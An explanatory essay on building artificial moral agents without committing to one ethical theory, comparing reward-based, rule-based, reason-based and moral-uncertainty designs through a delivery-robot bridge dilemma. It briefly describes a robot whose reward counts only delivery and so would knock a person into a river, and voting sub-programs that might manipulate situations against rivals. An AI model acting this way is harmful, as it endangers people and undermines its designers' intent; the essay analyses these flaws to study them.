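# Building artificial moral agents without committing to one ethical theory

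## Ethical theories, moral reasons and a delivery robot at a bridge

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it acts. Machine ethics, the field that tries to build such machines, has become more pressing as machines begin to operate among people. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that industrial robots and automated trains are either closed off from people or unable to do damage, whereas driverless cars operate among people and can do damage. The same is true of a delivery robot on a public pavement. Its builders gave it one job, which doesn't cover what to do when it comes across a man who has collapsed beside the kerb.

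Such a machine needs some way of telling what morality requires, but philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an act right. Some researchers think a machine can do without an answer. The most developed proposal comes from Kevin Baum, Lisa Dargasz, Felix Jahn and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Since 2024 they have worked on an agent that acts on moral reasons, such as the fact that someone is drowning, rather than on a complete ethical theory.

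Calling the machine an agent does not imply that it is conscious or responsible for what it does. Charisi and colleagues describe the debate over whether an artificial entity can be a moral agent as far from settled, and suggest treating moral agency as a matter of degree. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) avoid the debate by aiming for a machine that behaves as if it were a moral agent, whether or not it is one.

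Jahn and colleagues' own example is a chatbot that gives mental health support. It ought to help the patient, keep private information private and follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, but keeping it private stops the chatbot from preventing the harm effectively. If the patient also pleads with the chatbot not to intervene, reporting the location would also go against their wishes. No single rule of professional conduct settles what the chatbot should do. Jahn and colleagues stress that they chose the case for illustration and do not endorse a hasty use of AI in psychotherapy.

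### Two families of ethical theory

Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences. In the classic version, utilitarianism, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would bring a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* uses the example of a promise to show what this excludes. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people, not because of the promise itself.

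Deontology is the family of theories on which duties require or forbid some acts, and good consequences do not simply override those duties. In its most familiar forms, an agent may not kill an innocent person even to stop others from killing several innocent people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts consequentialist and deontological theories using a case known as Transplant. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and the surgeon could supply these by killing a sixth patient, who is healthy. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist who judges each act by its results must say that the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient, while a deontologist says that the surgeon may not.

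Some consequentialists assess general rules instead of single acts, and expect a rule against killing patients to do more good than a rule that allows it. Deontologists do not forbid every act that causes a death. Many would let a bystander turn a runaway trolley away from five trapped workers towards one, but would not let anyone push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. To explain the difference, some appeal to intention, and ask whether the agent aims at the harm or only foresees it. Others appeal to causation, and treat doing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. Because they draw different distinctions, deontologists who agree about the surgeon can disagree about the robot at the bridge.

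Philosophers still disagree about which ethical theory is correct and, as Dargasz (2025) notes in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, about whether there is a single correct theory at all. An engineer therefore cannot look up the right theory and program it in.

### Reasons and obligations

People still make moral decisions, and they usually explain them by citing reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of or against doing something. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone present, that is a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls such reasons pro tanto, meaning that they have force but can be outweighed or otherwise defeated by other reasons. A person's overall obligation is what they ought to do given all the reasons for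 and against. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, they ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, they may tell it but are not obliged to.

A defeated reason is still a reason. The joke is still funny, and if the sensitive guest leaves the room, its being funny is enough to justify telling it. This is the main difference between a pro tanto reason and a rule without exceptions, and it makes reasons attractive for a machine that will face situations its designers did not foresee.

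Weight is a metaphor, though, and it may mislead engineers in particular. It suggests that each reason has a fixed weight, so a machine could add up the weights on each side and compare the totals. Some philosophers hold instead that the combined force of two reasons need not equal the sum of their separate forces, that a reason's force can change with the context, and that some reasons may not be comparable at all. Baum and colleagues replace weights with an order of priority, in which one reason takes precedence over another when the two conflict.

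An agent can also do what the reasons favour without acting on those reasons. A corrupt finance minister might introduce a tax on sugary drinks that reduces child obesity, but do it because the tax helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity is a normative reason for the tax, but it is not her reason for introducing it. Similarly, a robot that stays off a bridge only because its package is going elsewhere avoids pushing anyone by accident, since the people on the bridge played no part in its choice.

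Finally, an agent may not know all the relevant facts. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined someone whose light switch will, by a freak coincidence, cause a flash that burns the neighbour. The burn seems to be a strong reason not to flip the switch, yet few people would say the person did wrong by flipping it, since they could not have known. Some philosophers conclude that only facts available to an agent bear on what it ought to do. Others distinguish what one ought to do given all the facts from what one ought to do given what one knows. Machines with limited sensors will often be missing relevant facts, like the person in Thomson's example.

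### A robot that learns from rewards

Baum and colleagues build their agent on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. At each step the agent finds itself in a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a strategy that determines which action to take in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where "expected" means averaged over whatever chance may bring. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted sum is

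r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the less a late reward counts.

Dargasz applies this to a robot delivering a package. The state is the robot's position, the actions are moves in four directions, and the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. She suggests a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a delivery at the tenth step worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and a delivery at the fiftieth step worth about 0.61. The best policy is therefore the quickest one, even though the reward includes no separate term for speed.

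If a person is in the robot's way, waiting ten steps for them to move lowers its score by about a tenth. Knocking them into a river does not lower the score, because the reward depends only on the package. The resulting policy comes from what the designers left out of the reward, not from malice.

An engineer could close the gap by changing the rewards, or by keeping them and adding a shield, which removes impermissible actions before the agent chooses. Shields come from research on safe reinforcement learning, where they keep an agent out of dangerous states. If a person is on the bridge, a shield can remove only the step that leads onto it, and the policy then picks the best of the remaining actions. Shields suit prohibitions well, but rescuing someone is different because, as Dargasz notes, the robot has to put aside one task and take up another.

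### The bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) places a robot in a small grid world. A narrow bridge connects land in the north and south, and every other square is water. The robot starts at a random spot on the northern shore and must deliver a package to a spot on the southern shore as fast as possible. People wander around, and now and then one falls off the bridge. If the robot enters a bridge square where someone is standing, that person falls into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the robot rescues them. The robot can move in four directions, stand still, or pull a person out of a neighbouring water square.

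The simulation labels each state with whichever of the morally relevant facts apply, "a person is on the bridge" or "a person is drowning" or both, so the robot does not have to work out from camera images that somebody is in trouble. This allows the moral problem to be studied separately from the hard problem of perception. Four situations can arise.

In the simplest scenario, nobody is at risk and the robot should just deliver its package. In another, a person is in the water, and the robot should interrupt the delivery to save them, which Baum and colleagues call seemingly indisputable. In a third, a person on the bridge is blocking the shortest route, and the robot should let them cross first.

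Two rules cover these cases. The rescue rule is "if a person is in the water, rescue them", and the no-push rule is "if a person is on the bridge, do not push them off". The 2024 paper describes the second duty as waiting in front of the bridge, while Dargasz later describes it as not pushing. Both rules are default rules, meaning that each derives an obligation from a morally relevant fact but can be overridden by a stronger rule.

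In the fourth situation, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, exactly on the robot's path to the first. The robot could obey both rules if it had another route to the drowning person, but it has to cross the bridge. Crossing would throw the second person into the water, and if the robot waits, the first may drown.

A consequentialist compares how likely each person is to die under each option. With one life at stake on either side, the comparison is close and depends on details. If the robot can pull out the first person and then go back for the one it pushed, going is better, but it may reach neither in time. Dargasz lists the factors that sway people's intuitions here: how likely the push is, how much harm it would do, and whether the robot could still complete the rescue in time without it. In her version of the story, a collision only risks pushing the person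 off, whereas in the 2024 version it always does, and that difference alone could change a consequentialist's answer.

A deontologist who thinks doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it would say the robot should wait. One who looks mainly at intention may hesitate. The man in front of the trolley has to be hit for the plan to work, whereas the robot's plan would work just as well if the person on the bridge jumped aside. Their fall is a side effect, and some deontologists allow that a good enough result can justify a harmful side effect. It is again an open question whether one rescue is good enough when it may kill another person. So an engineer who had settled on deontology would still not know what to build.

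Baum and colleagues call the situation a moral dilemma in a weak sense, a conflict between moral requirements. They leave open whether one of the options is nonetheless right. They propose setting that question aside and requiring instead that the robot's action be morally justifiable, meaning that the normative reasons, taken together, actually support it. They distinguish this from justification by the reasons the agent itself has. A robot that has never learned to treat drowning as a reason for rescue could pass the second test even if it left a person to drown. The two tests give the same result only if the robot has all the relevant reasons. In this proposal, it acquires them through corrections from a moral judge, which is a person, group or module with the authority to correct the agent's reasons.

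For the fourth situation they choose, as an example, a priority order that puts rescue first, and they find it intuitively convincing that a robot acting on this order has good reasons. Many readers will agree, but the deontologist who would have waited will not. The dispute may therefore have moved to the choice of order rather than gone away.

Dargasz is optimistic that a machine can act on good moral reasons before anyone knows which ethical theory is right, because people rarely know this and still act on such reasons. Someone who sees a stranger in a river recognises a reason to help, and when reasons conflict, people can usually decide which comes first. Charisi and colleagues give grounds for caution about extending this to machines. People bring common-sense judgements to every moral case, and advice about good behaviour may be enough for them. A machine has no such judgements unless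 somebody programs them in. It needs an algorithm, and whoever writes it has to make explicit much that people leave unsaid.

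## Do rewards and rules commit a machine to an ethical theory?

Engineers who build artificial moral agents seldom announce an ethical theory. Typically they either give a learning agent extra rewards for behaving well, or write down moral rules and block the actions that break them. Dargasz argues that both groups have taken a side in moral philosophy anyway. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

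1. No ethical theory is generally accepted, and no family of theories is either.
2. A design that teaches morality through rewards presupposes consequentialism, because it judges actions by the numbers it assigns to their results.
3. A design that enforces fixed moral rules presupposes deontology, because it judges actions by whether they conform to the rules.
4. So a designer who does not want to bet on a disputed theory needs some other basis for the machine's moral decisions.

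Dargasz takes normative reasons to be that other basis. Most philosophers would agree that the ethical theories are in dispute. The claims about rewards and rules are less certain, and seeing how each kind of design works helps in assessing them.

### The ethical weight

A robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however much money that would save. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) seek a mathematical guarantee against such behaviour. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective instead of a single number. Here the objectives are the agent's own task and a moral objective, which penalises breaking norms and rewards praiseworthy acts.

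Every policy therefore has two scores, a task score and a moral score, each an expected discounted sum of rewards. Standard training methods need one score, so the designer merges them:

total score = task score + w × moral score

The number w is the ethical weight. If it is too small, the agent will break a norm whenever doing so raises its task score enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the cut-off above which the best policy overall is always ethical. They call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on either the norms or praiseworthy acts. They want the agent to learn the ethical policy with the highest task score.

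Their worked example is a small grid world in which rubbish blocks the agent's way and another agent is walking nearby. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It earns 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at the other agent. The first of the calculation's three steps is to find every policy that would be best for some positive weight, and this example has three such policies.

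| Policy | Task score | Moral score | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish away regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid throwing it at the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Take it to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The second step is to pick the two policies with the highest moral scores. The third is to find the weight, w, above which the morally better policy has the higher total score. Using the bin has the higher total when 0.59 + 2.4w is greater than 1.43 + 1.2w, so w must be greater than 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 0.71, and the agent learned to use the bin.

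They also prove that a large enough weight always exists if an ethical policy exists. A finite environment allows only finitely many policies that do not choose at random. Each unethical policy falls short on the moral score somewhere, so some weight is large enough to rank it below an ethical policy. The largest of these weights ranks every unethical policy below an ethical one.

The proviso matters in the bridge example. Suppose the designer treats pushing someone as a broken norm and rescuing someone as a praiseworthy act. When one person is drowning and another blocks the way, the robot cannot do as well as possible at both avoiding pushes and rescuing people. No policy then meets the definition of an ethical policy, so the guarantee no longer applies. The designer can restore it by treating a failure to rescue as a broken norm too, because the method then only has to minimize the total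 penalty. But the relative size of the two penalties then determines which person the robot puts at risk.

Dargasz objects to this feature of reward-based designs. Suppose a push has a reward of −1, a rescue has a reward of 1, and the robot would complete the rescue five steps after the push. At a discount factor of 0.99, crossing the bridge scores −1 + 0.95 = −0.05 and waiting scores 0, so the robot waits. If the reward for a rescue is raised to 1.1, crossing scores about +0.05 and the robot crosses. A designer could make that change while tuning the system, without considering which duty comes first.

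A later article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to several moral values. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that has to balance safety, comfort and getting to its destination. The vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks these values. The mathematics guarantees that the vehicle will respect the ranking it is given, but a person still has to choose that ranking.

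### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Emery Neufeld and colleagues instead add a shield, called the normative supervisor, that checks the agent's options against a set of norms. The agent first learns its task in the usual way. At each step, the supervisor receives a description of the situation as a list of propositions, such as "there is a person on the bridge". It combines these with the norms, works out which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and removes the forbidden ones.

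The supervisor sorts the actions using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Neufeld and colleagues chose a defeasible version, which means its rules can be overridden, like the two default rules at the bridge. If every available action breaks some rule, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. They tried the design on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player may not eat ghosts.

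Dargasz grants that this gives designers more control than rewards do. At the bridge, they could state that rescuing a drowning person takes priority over not pushing anyone, instead of hoping that the rewards produce that priority. But she objects that processing moral facts through rules is central to deontological theories, so whoever builds such a supervisor has committed the machine to one of them.

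### Duties written as rewards

An agent that maximises rewards need not be a consequentialist, because its designer chooses what the rewards are for. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik examine which moral concepts fit which parts of a reinforcement learning system. They observe that a reward is assigned to a state together with the action the agent takes in it. A designer can therefore penalise breaking a promise as such, with the same penalty whether or not anyone suffers for it later. A classic utilitarian would reject that penalty because it ignores the later effects, which are all that count on the utilitarian view.

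The choice of penalty can even reproduce a typical deontological verdict. Suppose a second, faulty robot is about to push two people off the bridge, and the delivery robot can stop it only by pushing one person off. If the designer set a penalty of 1 for every person whom anyone pushes into the water, the delivery robot will push one person to spare two. If the penalty applies only to its own pushes, it will not push anyone, because pushing would bring a penalty of 1 and holding back would bring none. The second design still works by adding up numbers, but it produces the same verdict as the deontologist who forbids the surgeon to kill one patient to save five.

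Philosophers call this kind of restatement consequentializing. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argue that it can be applied to a very wide range of moral theories. Portmore takes whatever a theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and counts it as relevant to how good the outcome is. If a theory forbids the surgeon to kill, the restated version ranks any outcome in which she has killed below the outcome in which five patients die of organ failure. The ranking is relative to her, since another surgeon need not rank her killing so low. The restated theory requires her to bring about the best available outcome by her own ranking, so she does what the original theory required.

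Dargasz claims that moral rewards place the agent within a consequentialist framework. She also claims that rewards can implement only theories that can be restated in consequentialist terms, and adds that philosophers dispute whether all theories can be. If "consequentialist" covers every theory that can be restated this way, a designer who uses rewards has committed to very little, because common versions of deontology qualify. In the narrower sense, one ranking of outcomes holds for everybody, so a robot that is penalised only for its own pushes is not a consequentialist. Either way, using rewards does not commit the designer to the theory that deontologists oppose.

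The weaker claim has more support. Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argues that restatement has limits if "consequentialism" is to mean anything definite. One limit arises in the narrower sense just mentioned, which requires the ranking to be the same for every agent. Such a ranking cannot capture a duty of each person not to kill even to prevent killings by others.

Another limit concerns moral dilemmas in the strong sense, in which every option is wrong. Some theories allow for these. But a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, so if choosing a top option is right, there is always a right option. The same holds in reinforcement learning, since a finite environment always has an optimal policy. The limit is slightly less severe in Knoks and Slavkovik's analysis, which distinguishes an action that is bad locally, because its own reward is negative,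 from one that is wrong, because it is not part of the optimal policy. A robot that pushes one person in order to rescue another could still incur a penalty for the push, which would indicate that something bad had happened but not that the robot had acted wrongly.

### One push now or two later

A robot penalised only for its own pushes may still break a strict constraint against pushing. Suppose its brakes are failing. If it rolls on, it will unavoidably push two people off the bridge in ten steps' time. It can stop now only by running into one person and pushing them off. Each push carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the two later pushes carry a discounted penalty of 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.81. The robot therefore pushes one person now, for a penalty of 1, although the strict constraint forbids it.

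Making the penalty larger does not help. At 1,000 per push, the robot compares 1,000 with about 1,810 and still pushes. The ethical weight of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stops the task from outweighing morality, but it multiplies every moral penalty by the same amount, so the trade-offs between them stay the same. Their definition of an ethical policy would select the push, because no other policy has a smaller expected penalty on the norms.

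A smaller discount factor changes the result because the robot then gives less weight to what happens later. At 0.9, the discounted penalty for the two later pushes is only about 0.70, and the robot rolls on. But if the two people were one step away, the penalty would be 1.8, and the robot would again choose to push. To make it refuse to push however many people were at risk on the next step, the designer would have to set the discount factor to 0. The robot would then ignore everything beyond the present step and would never set out to reach a drowning person.

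The robot's choice at a discount factor of 0.99 does not fit ordinary consequentialism very well either. If the two people were 69 steps away instead of ten, their combined penalty would fall just below 1 and the robot would let itself roll into them. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally has no reason to care less about a harm because it comes a minute later. Discounting makes sense for deliveries, but discounting moral penalties gives results that neither family of theories supports.

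The designer can fix this by penalising only the pushes that the robot could have avoided at the moment of pushing. By the time the robot reaches the two people, it can't avoid them, so those pushes carry no penalty. Pushing now is avoidable and carries a penalty of 1, so the robot rolls on, as the constraint requires. More generally, a designer who knows which actions are forbidden in each state can set a penalty of 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. As long as every state has at least one permitted action, a large enough ethical weight will ensure that the robot never takes a forbidden one.

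So rewards can enforce a strict constraint, but the designer first has to work out what the deontological theory forbids in every state, and the rewards only record the answers. Critics of consequentializing in philosophy similarly argue that the restated theory may give the right verdicts, but only because someone used the original theory to draw up the ranking.

### What rewards cannot express

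In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues (2021) study the limits of rewards without reference to any ethical theory. They consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action, not on what the agent did earlier. They describe tasks in several ways, such as a set of acceptable policies. These rewards can capture many tasks, but for each kind of description the researchers find tasks that no such reward function can capture. They also give an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

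A requirement of equal treatment illustrates the problem. Suppose a robot meets one person at a first door and another at a second. It may let both go first or neither, but it must treat them alike. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, giving way and going ahead must be equally good at each door. But then giving way at one door and going ahead at the other is also optimal, so the rewards do not exclude unequal treatment. The designer can fix this by adding a record of what the robot did at the first door to the state. Whether rewards can express such a requirement therefore depends on how much history the state contains, and a designer who notices the problem can often remove it.

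Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, reach a more pessimistic result. They find that a single reward of the usual kind cannot express most tasks in each of three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should be cautious about risk, and tasks that concern what the agent is able to do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. One reward can capture several objectives only if the designer is willing to combine them as a weighted sum.

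Some moral views do not fit that description. Suppose a robot has one dose of medicine and two patients with equal claims to it. On one view of fairness, it should toss a coin, because this makes the lower of the two patients' chances as high as possible. Let a be the reward for treating the first patient, b the reward for treating the second, and p the probability that the robot treats the first. Its expected reward is p × a + (1 − p) × b. If a and b differ, the robot does best by always treating the patient with the higher reward. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good, so tossing a fair coin is no better than always treating the first patient. To require the toss, a designer would have to make "toss a coin" a separate action and reward it, which again means deciding on the answer first.

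Several researchers respond by refusing to reduce morality to one number. Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that single-number rewards may be a poor way to align a system when values or stakeholders conflict, and propose a list of rewards instead. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts such a list to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. It considers every policy for which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. This avoids hiding a moral judgement in a sum, but the robot can follow only one policy at a time, so someone has to choose among them.

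Baum and colleagues add a more basic worry, that moral rewards presuppose that the moral quality of an action can be expressed as a quantity. This is only partly fair. In a design that gives −1 to every forbidden action and 0 to the rest, the numbers are only labels. Once duties conflict and the designer has to choose between −1 and −1.1, the numbers become measurements, and it is hard to say what they measure. Knoks and Slavkovik have a related reservation, that an action normally has several reasons for and against it, of different kinds, whereas a reward combines them into one number. They think reasons should be more than numbers that can always be added up.

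### Rules with consequentialist content

The claim that fixed rules presuppose deontology is weaker still, and may come partly from confusing "deontic" with "deontological". Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, which every ethical theory addresses, including utilitarianism. It doesn't specify why an act is obligatory.

A designer could give the supervisor a single rule: "if an action has the highest expected number of survivors, it is obligatory". A separate program would predict the results of each action and identify the one with that property for the supervisor. The supervisor would then apply its deontic logic as before, and the robot would behave as a consequentialist who cares only about survival.

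The designer could also keep the no-push rule for consequentialist reasons, as a consequentialist who judges general rules might. Even consequentialists who judge single acts often distinguish what makes an act right from how an agent should decide what to do. A robot that predicts badly may save more lives by never pushing anyone than by calculating each time, so they could install the rule and still believe that only results matter.

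Neufeld and colleagues used a rule to keep the player in Pac-Man from eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik describe an earlier project by Noothigattu and colleagues that aimed to do the same with rewards. That system observes games in which the player behaves as desired, infers rewards that would explain the behaviour, and trains a policy on them. It trains a second policy only to score points, and another component selects which policy to follow at each moment. If rewards made a machine consequentialist and rules made it deontological, the two teams would have built machines with opposing ethical theories to enforce the same prohibition.

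Rules limit a machine to considering the facts they mention. If the robot's description of its situation includes only "a person is on the bridge" and "a person is drowning", no rule can distinguish one drowning person from five, or a likely rescue from a hopeless one. Consequentialists and many deontologists would object to that limitation, which can be fixed by adding facts without changing the logic.

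If relying on rules were enough to make a machine deontological, Dargasz's own reason-based agent would be deontological too. Her account of how a normative supervisor would handle the bridge uses a rescue rule, a rule against pushing and an order between them, and her agent has the same three parts. Baum and colleagues say their approach differs in where the rules come from, because Neufeld's team fixes a norm base in advance while their own agent builds up its rules from feedback. This is a real difference in design, but an agent that learns its rules still relies on them.

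### How much of the argument survives

Dargasz has not shown that using rewards or rules commits designers to one family of ethical theories. Rewards can enforce typical deontological duties, and rules can give consequentialist instructions. A designer who is undecided between the two families can therefore use either technique, so it does not follow that some other basis is needed.

A narrower version of her point about rewards does hold. By default, rewards turn every conflict into a trade-off, so a designer who wants something else has to build it in case by case. Theories that require lotteries, or on which some situations have no right option, fit badly or not at all. Rewards therefore favour some theories without committing the machine to one. Rules as such do not seem to have a comparable bias, although any particular set of rules will leave something out.

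Both techniques also require someone to settle conflicts between duties, either by choosing the sizes of the rewards or by ranking the rules. This commits them to particular moral judgements, which can be a smaller commitment than adopting a theory, because people with different theories may agree that a rescue comes first. But it also demands something a theory may not, since a deontologist who is undecided about the blocked bridge still has to tell the robot what to do there.

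Her complaint about control also holds, and it does not depend on any claim about ethical theories. A reviewer can inspect a priority order between two rules and object to it. A reward of 1.1 instead of 1 may have the same effect on who is rescued, but the reviewer would have to work through the discounting to find out. Baum and colleagues similarly object that an agent trained on moral rewards offers no explicit justification for what it does. Knoks and Slavkovik call "it maximized the reward" an uninformative answer to someone who asks why a machine acted as it did.

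## Other ways to avoid choosing one theory

A designer who does not want to commit to one ethical theory has alternatives to the reason-based agent. According to Charisi and colleagues, engineers who build moral reasoning out of logical rules usually choose a theory before they build the system, and the system keeps it for as long as it is in use. A designer can instead give the machine several theories, collect moral judgements and leave theories out, or rely on a language model's judgement. Each option still requires the designer to supply something that people with different moral views could dispute.

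### One engine, several principles

The smallest change is to make the moral principle an input. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) splits an agent's morality into two parts. The theory of the good contains rules that label acts as good or bad, such as "lying is bad". The theory of the right contains principles for reconciling those labels with what the agent wants and can do. The agent works out which actions are possible, which serve its desires and which are moral. It then checks the actions against every principle it knows and chooses one using an order of preference among the principles.

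In their example, a man hides in a friend's house. A killer comes to the door, asks where the man is, and threatens to kill the friend too unless he cooperates. The friend has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and he also wants to avoid trouble with the killer. One of the three principles is the doctrine of double effect. It permits an act with a bad effect only if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the harm is not the means to the good, and the good is great enough to justify the harm.

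| Action | Do what a moral rule or a desire supports | Avoid what a moral rule forbids | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Lie | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Refuse to answer | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The friend refuses to answer. Refusing satisfies all three principles, so it would win under any order of preference, and the example does not really test the order. If refusing is not an option, the friend tells the truth and gives the man up, although most people would want him to lie. Telling the truth satisfies every principle that lying satisfies and one more, so it wins whichever principle comes first. Reordering the principles therefore cannot help. The problem lies in the rules and principles themselves, and Cointe and colleagues accept that these need more precise definitions.

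The separation is more useful when one agent judges another. In a second example, Robin Hood judges that Little John acted unethically by giving to Peter, because Robin Hood does not believe Peter is poor. Little John does believe it, and when the program uses his beliefs instead, the gift is ethical by Robin Hood's own principles. The program can thus show that the two agents disagree about the facts but need not disagree about ethics.

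*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA, a more detailed engine that takes a principle and a model of a situation and returns a verdict. The model lists the available actions, what each causes, what the agent intends, and a number for how good or bad each consequence is. HERA can check the same model against utilitarianism, double effect and a Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

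A care robot could get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The false belief counts as −1, good health as +5 and poor health as −5. Lying therefore scores 4 and not lying scores −5, so utilitarianism permits only the lie. The Pareto principle permits both options, because lying is better for Mr Smith's health but gives him a false belief. Double effect forbids the lie, because the false belief is the means of getting him to exercise.

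The principles also give different verdicts on the blocked bridge. Suppose each life counts as 1, crossing saves one person and drowns another, and waiting does the reverse. Utilitarianism and the Pareto principle permit both options. HERA's version of double effect forbids crossing, because it requires the good to be greater than the harm and the two are equal. It would permit crossing if two people were in the water instead of one.

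Lindner and colleagues see this kind of disagreement as useful. A plan that satisfies several principles may be acceptable to more people, and a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a human. That would work well for Mr Smith's robot, which has all afternoon to decide, but at the bridge, hesitating has the same result as waiting.

The engine also has moral content of its own. Whether a designer chooses utilitarianism or double effect, HERA counts an act as the cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In another example, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. HERA's version of double effect permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so by HERA's definition, throwing him into the sea does not cause his death. Many deontologists would say that it clearly does.

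HERA can also represent uncertainty about what is valuable. One robot starts out not knowing whether it is good or bad to bake a cake or to kill three people. After it sees someone praise a cake, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under double effect. Under utilitarianism it stays at 0.5, because a good act is still wrong if a better one is available, and the robot doesn't know whether killing is better. But the robot has no probabilities for utilitarianism and double effect themselves, so it cannot combine their verdicts.

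### Weighing theories by their probability

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty suggest assigning such probabilities. Someone may be 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in deontology, and ought to take both into account. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, bring the idea to learning agents. Each theory gets a credence C, the degree of belief in it, and a function W that scores every action by how choiceworthy it is on that theory. The simplest way to combine them is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

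expected choiceworthiness = C₁ × W₁ + C₂ × W₂ + …

In one of their examples, a trolley is heading for a group of people, here five. The agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to a side track where two people stand, or do nothing. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while their deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as much worse than switching. The table uses their scores and a credence of 0.5 in each theory.

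| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected | Expected, deontological scores × 10 | Expected, deontological scores ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 | −0.7 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 | −1.05 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

With the scores as given, the agent switches the trolley, a reasonable compromise that neither theory ranks first. Multiplying all the deontological scores by 10 doesn't change what a deontologist prefers, but it makes the agent choose to do nothing. Dividing the original scores by 10 instead makes it push the man. The agent's choice among the three actions therefore depends on the units used for the scores, which neither theory settles.

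Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues face a similar problem when they set the ethical weight, but they know what they want the weight to achieve. Here the designer would need to know how many utilitarian units of harm are as bad as one deontological violation. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that the two theories may have no common scale, but add that researchers could assume one exists and try to infer it from the choices that human experts recommend.

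They propose a vote in which each theory's influence is proportional to its credence, whatever the size of its scores. In the version they call Nash voting, a separate program votes on behalf of each theory. Every program gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and learns to spend it in the way that best serves its theory. The agent weights the votes by credence, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total.

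Giving each program a budget to spend on actions removes the problem of units but creates others. In a single trolley case, each program spends its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether two people are on the track or a thousand. Switching, the compromise, never wins because it is neither program's favourite. When the agent faces two trolley cases in a row and does not know how serious the second will be, the programs save some of their budget, and the number of people then affects the result. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that one program might steer the agent into situations that force a rival to use up its budget.

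Their alternative, variance voting, doesn't allow tactics. It subtracts the average from each theory's scores, then divides by their standard deviation, which measures their spread. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 has no effect on the result, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold. In the example above, the agent switches the trolley whatever units the scores use.

But under variance voting, adding an option that both theories rank last can change the result. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism can only switch the trolley towards one person or let it hit five. If variance voting is applied to this one decision, the agent switches. Now add a doomsday button, which has the lowest score under both theories, −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. The utilitarian scores are now so spread out that the difference between one person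 and five almost disappears after the division, and the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their trained agents.

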